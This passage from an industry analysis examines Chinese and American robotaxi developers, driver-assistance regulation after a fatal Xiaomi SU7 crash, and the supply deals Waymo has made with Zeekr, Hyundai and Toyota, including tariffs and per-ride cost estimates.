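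Low fares in China make it hard to profit even from cheap robotaxis, so both companies are expanding abroad. They also want partners to buy the cars. Pony.ai supplies the driving system and takes a share of the fares or a licence fee (每日经济新闻, *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现*, 2026). This arrangement lets a company grow with much less money and without owning a factory.

Pony.ai and WeRide have also tried selling driver assistance based on their driverless work. Pony.ai set up such a business in 2023 and left it in 2024, partly because the cars it was meant for did not reach large volumes. WeRide has delivered more than 100,000 systems, including for models from the established carmaker GAC. Its experience suggests that a firm can start with driverless cars and add driver assistance later, though few have managed to go from driver assistance to driverless cars.

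### Roadworks near Tongling

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, with its driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi, the car detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, but the car hit a concrete barrier at around 97 km/h within a few seconds of the warning, killing three university students.

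The SU7 was a Level 2 car, so it did not have to give its driver the ten seconds to take over that UN rules require of eyes-off cars. It was the cheapest version of the model and had no lidar. Lidar might not have prevented the crash, because the software would also have had to understand that the lane was closed.

China's industry ministry responded within three weeks, telling representatives of nearly 60 companies on 16 April not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. BYD had launched God's Eye two months earlier under the slogan "Intelligent Driving for All". The ministry also restricted the testing of unfinished software on customers and tightened its control of updates, which slows down firms on the staged route.

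A mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, will follow. The ministry's September 2025 draft proposed applying it from 2027 and required cars to check that drivers were paying attention. *BYD gains safety-management certification ahead of China's mandatory L2 standard* (Monika, 2026) reports that BYD was one of the main organisations that helped write the standard, and that in July 2026 it announced a related certification of its safety management. BYD says every car with God's Eye exceeds the minimum requirements.

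This somewhat supports the premise that experience with regulators helps established carmakers, because a large manufacturer can influence a technical standard and prepare for it early. But the standard covers cars with drivers, and it may require better driver monitoring in the cheapest cars, where the cost of each extra part matters most.

### Eyes-off permits without customers

In December 2025 the ministry approved China's first two eyes-off cars, both from established, state-owned carmakers. Changan's Deepal SL03 is allowed to drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing.

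The permits covered trials by companies the ministry had named, which run the cars themselves, so private buyers could not use the feature. China has therefore been more cautious than Germany, which let Mercedes-Benz sell its system to the public. Carmakers in China have so far not had to persuade customers to pay for such a system.

Much earlier, in August 2022, the newcomer Baidu had won permits for the harder task of carrying paying passengers in Wuhan and Chongqing with no driver in the car. Chinese regulators evidently did not require a firm to have sold cars or offered eyes-off driving before letting it remove the driver.

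### Where the savings went

Low costs have helped put driverless cars on the road in China, but these are robotaxis that newcomers developed for the purpose. The millions of cheap cars with driver assistance all still need a driver. They have contributed to driverless operation mainly by creating a market for lidar and other parts that the robotaxi companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also use.

Established carmakers build many robotaxis. Pony.ai's three current models come from BAIC, GAC and Toyota, and all three carry paying passengers without a driver. The carmakers' factories are useful to Pony.ai, but it can choose among the three companies, which limits what any one of them can charge.

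Foreign carmakers have lost ground in driver assistance as well. Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Toyota have used Momenta's technology, according to *Chinese self-driving firm Momenta eyes US$750m in Hong Kong IPO* (Qi, 2026). Audi sells cars in China with Huawei's system, and its parent company, Volkswagen, works with Xpeng. These carmakers had sold driver assistance for years before most of their Chinese suppliers existed, but in China they now buy it from those suppliers.

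BYD is in a stronger position because it develops its own system and makes many of its own parts. It is also the carmaker with the best claim to an advantage from volume. Yet it buys from Huawei, has a joint venture with Momenta to develop driver assistance with lidar, and put $15 million into Momenta's listing, which gives it a share in another company that benefits from volume.

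## Toyota and Hyundai: carmakers that supply vehicles to newcomers

Pony.ai can choose among three carmakers for its robotaxis, and Waymo has signed up four. Toyota works with both. Hyundai supplies Waymo and owns most of Motional, which competes with Waymo for passengers. These contracts test the premise that newcomers cannot easily copy carmakers' factories. If suitable vehicles are scarce, robotaxi operators will have to share their gains with the carmakers that build them, even those with no driving system of their own. Otherwise, operators will pay little more than the price of an ordinary car.

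### Where Waymo gets its cars

Herger (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership*, lists four models.

| | Built in | Number | Reported price without Waymo's equipment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jaguar I-Pace** | Austria | About 3,700 in the fleet | Not published | Out of production |
| **Zeekr Ojai** | Ningbo, China | Over 3,200 imported by August | $38,000, or $86,500 with the tariff | Carrying passengers |
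| **Hyundai Ioniq 5** | Georgia, United States | "Tens of thousands" planned | About $50,000 | First deliveries in autumn |
| **Toyota bZ4X** | Toyota City, Japan | Not published | Not published | Tests in Japan from 2027 |

In 2018, Waymo and Jaguar talked about building up to 20,000 I-Paces in two years. Waymo ended up with fewer than 4,000, so a carmaker can't count on selling as many vehicles as a robotaxi announcement mentions.

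The Ojai is an electric van that Waymo has developed since 2021 with Zeekr, a brand of the established Chinese carmaker Geely. Zeekr ships the vans without Chinese connectivity hardware or sensors. Waymo and the parts supplier Magna then install the driving system in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo made the van available to all riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in August 2026.

The import figure comes from shipping records that a research firm analysed for Forbes. Waymo has not confirmed it, but Zeekr has no other known American customer for the van, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). Only about 300 Ojais were in commercial service that August (ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities*, 2026), and nearly 1,000 were waiting at the Arizona plant, 凤凰网 reports. Waymo had therefore imported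 about ten times as many vans as it had in service. The time needed to fit out the vans, test them or prepare new cities evidently held it back that summer, rather than a shortage of vehicles.

### A tariff larger than the price of the van

American import declarations value an Ojai at about $38,000, according to Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The 127.5% tariff adds roughly $48,500 and Waymo's equipment about $25,000, for a total of $111,500. Morgan Stanley estimates $125,000 for a finished Ojai, and installation may explain much of the difference. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) puts the tariff at 102.5%, which would still make it larger than the van's declared value.

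The American government collects more from each Ojai than Zeekr does. Waymo is willing to pay about $86,500 for a van that cannot yet drive itself, while Zeekr receives roughly the model's Chinese retail price of $39,000. A carmaker that knew it was Waymo's only possible supplier would probably have charged more. However, the declared value may leave out money Waymo paid Zeekr to develop the van, so Zeekr's total income from the deal could be higher.

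Security rules may restrict these imports further. From the 2027 model year, a federal rule bans Chinese connectivity and driving software in cars sold in America. The rule also affects established carmakers such as Ford, which has asked for permission to keep selling the Lincoln Nautilus, a car with software installed in China (Bea, 2026, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned*). A bill in Congress would add limits on Chinese ownership that could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee considering the bill, said in July that it needed substantial revision (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*).

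If Ojai imports reached 5,100 by the end of 2026, the figure in the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026), and then stopped, Waymo would still need about 11,000 vehicles from other carmakers to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Toyota will only be testing in Japan by then, so most of them would have to come from Hyundai.

### Hyundai's spare electric-car capacity

Hyundai and Waymo announced their partnership in October 2024 and promised "significant volume over multiple years", according to Automotive World's *Hyundai's new AV foundry wins Waymo order*. In February 2026 people familiar with the talks put the volume at 50,000 Ioniq 5s by 2028 for about $2.5 billion, or $50,000 a car (Gasgoo's *Behind a Potential $2.5B Deal*). CleanTechnica (2026) doubted the price because ordinary buyers pay less for an Ioniq 5. Waymo's version has powered doors and backup steering and braking systems, which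 could account for some of the extra cost.

José Muñoz, Hyundai's chief executive, has since confirmed "tens of thousands" of cars and said that building robotaxis is already profitable (Popa 2026, *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*). He told reporters on 1 October that deliveries had begun, according to iNews24.

Hyundai has a pressing reason to want this business because it had a new plant in Georgia to fill when American demand for electric cars fell after the federal tax credit ended. It switched part of the plant to hybrids and is using Waymo's order to keep electric production going. Hyundai sells around 4 million cars a year, so 50,000 cars over three years would be less than half a percent of its sales, but the order matters much more to the Georgia plant.

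On these figures, Hyundai could raise its price by about 70% before an Ojai, including the tariff, became the cheaper vehicle. If the reported price is right, Hyundai won the order by building in America but kept little of the saving. It may negotiate better terms next time if Congress bars the Ojai.

### Motional competes with Hyundai's customer

Hyundai founded Motional in 2020 with Aptiv, an American parts supplier, and contributed money and services worth about $2 billion. By 2024 Aptiv no longer wanted to fund Motional and cut its stake from 50% to 15%. Hyundai invested about $1 billion more and took control. Motional laid off about 40% of its staff that May and postponed its driverless service to 2026.

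Hyundai has therefore spent about $3 billion, less than a third of what GM spent on Cruise. The service opened on 2 December 2026. Dnistran reports in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* that it has only a handful of Ioniq 5s, which run from noon to 10 p.m. in the busiest parts of Las Vegas. Customers book through Uber at no extra cost. Motional wants hundreds of cars in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of the year, but that target includes test cars.

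Motional's cars have driven just over a million miles autonomously in Las Vegas since 2022. They carried safety monitors until this year, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). Waymo's fleet covers a million driverless miles in about two days. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also carry passengers in Las Vegas.

Waymo is thus buying cars from Hyundai, the owner of its competitor Motional, and soon both Waymo and Motional will be running Ioniq 5s. Hyundai has little reason to limit Waymo's supply to favour Motional while Motional has so few cars. The conflict of interest would become serious if Motional grew and both companies needed the same production line. For now, Hyundai stands to gain whichever company succeeds, because it sells cars to Waymo and owns Motional's driving system.

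Hyundai also wants Motional to help improve its driver assistance. The group plans a common set of sensors, based on Nvidia's technology, so that Hyundai, Kia, Motional and 42dot, its software company, can use each other's recordings, according to 新浪汽车's *基于艾尼氪5打造，现代2026Q4交付首批Waymo自动驾驶出租车* (2026). The group's new supervised system is due in 2028. Motional's cars will have been driverless for about two years by then, so Motional has not had to wait for better driver assistance.

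### Toyota's two partners

Toyota and Waymo reached a preliminary agreement in April 2025 to develop a new vehicle platform for autonomous driving and explore how to use Waymo's technology in privately owned Toyotas, according to Waymo (2025).

Eighteen months later, Toyota and Waymo had a plan for robotaxis. Toyota will build a version of the bZ4X, an electric SUV it already sells, and test it with Waymo in Japan in 2027 (Toyota, 2026). Britain and other markets will follow. The companies have not announced a price or a number of cars. They say they will start to "scale" the fleet in 2027, but they describe only tests for that year. They say only that they will continue to explore possibilities for private cars.

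Toyota will do more of the work than Hyundai. It will assemble the car and install Waymo's hardware in the same plant, whereas Hyundai sends its cars to Magna for installation. CleanTechnica's *Hyundai Partners With Waymo To Produce An IONIQ 5 Robotaxi* (2026), written after a trip that Hyundai paid for, reports that Hyundai first told visitors its robotaxi would be the first built entirely by a carmaker, then changed its account when they asked for details. Installing the equipment on the production line should be cheaper at high volume. It also makes Toyota harder to replace, because Waymo would have to find another car and move the installation.

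Toyota's work with Pony.ai is further along. Toyota invested $400 million in the Chinese company in 2020. In 2023 the two agreed to form a joint venture with GAC Toyota, Toyota's partnership with the carmaker GAC, and planned to invest more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million). GAC Toyota began series production of a driverless bZ4X in February 2026 and aimed to build about 1,000 that year. That would be more than a third of Pony.ai's September fleet, but about one ten-thousandth of Toyota's annual car sales.

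Like Hyundai, Toyota now does business with two competing developers. These alliances resemble the "Mark III" pattern that Jacobides and colleagues describe, in which established firms survive by working with newcomers. The alliances have also cost far less than buying and running a developer.

### What Waymo would lose by switching

At least eight carmakers have agreed to supply vehicles for driverless fleets. Geely, BAIC and GAC build theirs in China. The others are Hyundai, Toyota, Volkswagen and two young American electric-car makers, Lucid and Rivian. WardsAuto reports that Uber plans to add up to 20,000 Lucids and 50,000 Rivians to its network. Tesla and Zoox also build robotaxis, but only for their own fleets.

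An American operator that wants to avoid both tariffs and Chinese parts has far fewer choices, because only Hyundai, Lucid and Rivian build their vehicles in the United States. Uber has promised to invest $300 million in Lucid and up to $1.25 billion in Rivian. It gets shares in return, but it might have committed less if it could buy suitable cars from any carmaker at short notice.

An operator that changes carmakers mostly loses time. Engineers have to mount and calibrate the sensors on the new vehicle, adapt the software to its size and braking, and test the result. Waymo uses its sixth-generation driving system in both the Ojai and the Ioniq 5, so its maps and most of its software carry over. But Hyundai took two years from agreement to first deliveries, and the purpose-built Ojai took five years to reach its first public riders.

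A carmaker also loses if the operator leaves, because few other customers want cars with duplicated steering and powered doors. In Teece's terms, both firms have made specialised investments. Waymo limits its own risk by using several suppliers, and European rules give it another reason to do so. Popa notes that the only approval covering a fully automated car across the EU allows 1,500 cars a year of each type. An operator with three models could therefore put three times as many cars on the road as it could with one.

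### What the vehicle adds to the cost of a ride

The table shows the estimated cost of a ride in an Ioniq 5 that gives 24 rides a day, as Waymo's cars do in California. The estimate uses the earlier assumptions of a $20 fare, a $1 billion development budget, and three-quarters of each fare going to buying and running the cars. It also assumes that the car lasts five years.

| | With 4,000 cars | With 20,000 cars |
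|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ($50,000) | $1.14 | $1.14 |
| Sensors and computer ($25,000) | $0.57 | $0.57 |
| Charging, cleaning, insurance, staff and other running costs | $13.29 | $13.29 |
| Development of the driving system | $28.54 | $5.71 |
| **Total** | **$43.54** | **$20.71** |
| **Vehicle's share** | **3%** | **6%** |

The running costs are the least certain figure, but even if they were half as high, the vehicle's share would still be small, at about 8% with 20,000 cars.

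If Hyundai raised its price by $10,000 per car, each ride would cost Waymo only 23 cents more. An operator short of cars could easily afford this, so a carmaker can charge more when its customer has no other supplier. When several suppliers compete, the carmaker earns an ordinary profit. At an assumed margin of 10%, Hyundai would make a one-time profit of $250 million from 50,000 cars. On the same assumptions, those cars would leave Waymo about $2.2 billion a year to cover development and profit.

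These contracts therefore only modestly support the premise about factories. Waymo needs carmakers, and Hyundai profits from that, but so far no single carmaker has been able to demand a large share of the fares.

### Waymo's system in private cars

Toyota would have a much stronger position if it sold Waymo's system to private buyers, because Waymo would then need Toyota's dealers, which a robotaxi service doesn't, to reach customers in thousands of towns. Toyota sells about 10 million cars a year. If 1% of them had Waymo's system, that would be about 100,000 cars a year, or 25 times Waymo's current fleet.

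Waymo might want this too. On the figures above, it earns about $43,800 a year from each robotaxi after running costs. About 37 private owners paying Tesla's subscription price would bring in the same amount, so 100,000 new subscribers would match about 2,700 robotaxis, before deducting any costs of the subscriptions or Toyota's share.

However, Waymo's system is hard to put in a family car. Hardware that costs $25,000 comes to $2,500 a year over ten years, more than twice the price of Tesla's subscription. A robotaxi can spread this cost over dozens of rides a day, while a family car is parked most of the time. Waymo also cleans and checks its own cars and keeps them inside the areas it has mapped. Private owners would want to drive to places where the system doesn't work, and would need remote help when it got stuck. The companies may have to start with a cheaper system that still needs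 a driver outside certain cities.

If they succeeded, established carmakers would benefit from their existing distribution, as the business claim predicts. But Toyota would have reached full self-driving without turning its own driver assistance into a driverless system. The technology would have come from the direct route, and any carmaker with a good dealer network could sell it, including one that had barely invested in driver assistance.

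How Toyota and Waymo would divide the profit is less clear. Jacobides and colleagues describe a scenario from earlier research in which every car needs one outside company's operating system and carmakers come to depend on it. They also note that many people in the 1990s expected large parts suppliers to take over the industry, but carmakers kept control of the design and most of the profit. Waymo would be in a stronger position than those suppliers if no one else could offer a comparable system. Toyota would get better terms if Tesla began selling driverless cars to the public, because Waymo would then need a large carmaker quickly. Toyota could also turn to Pony.ai.
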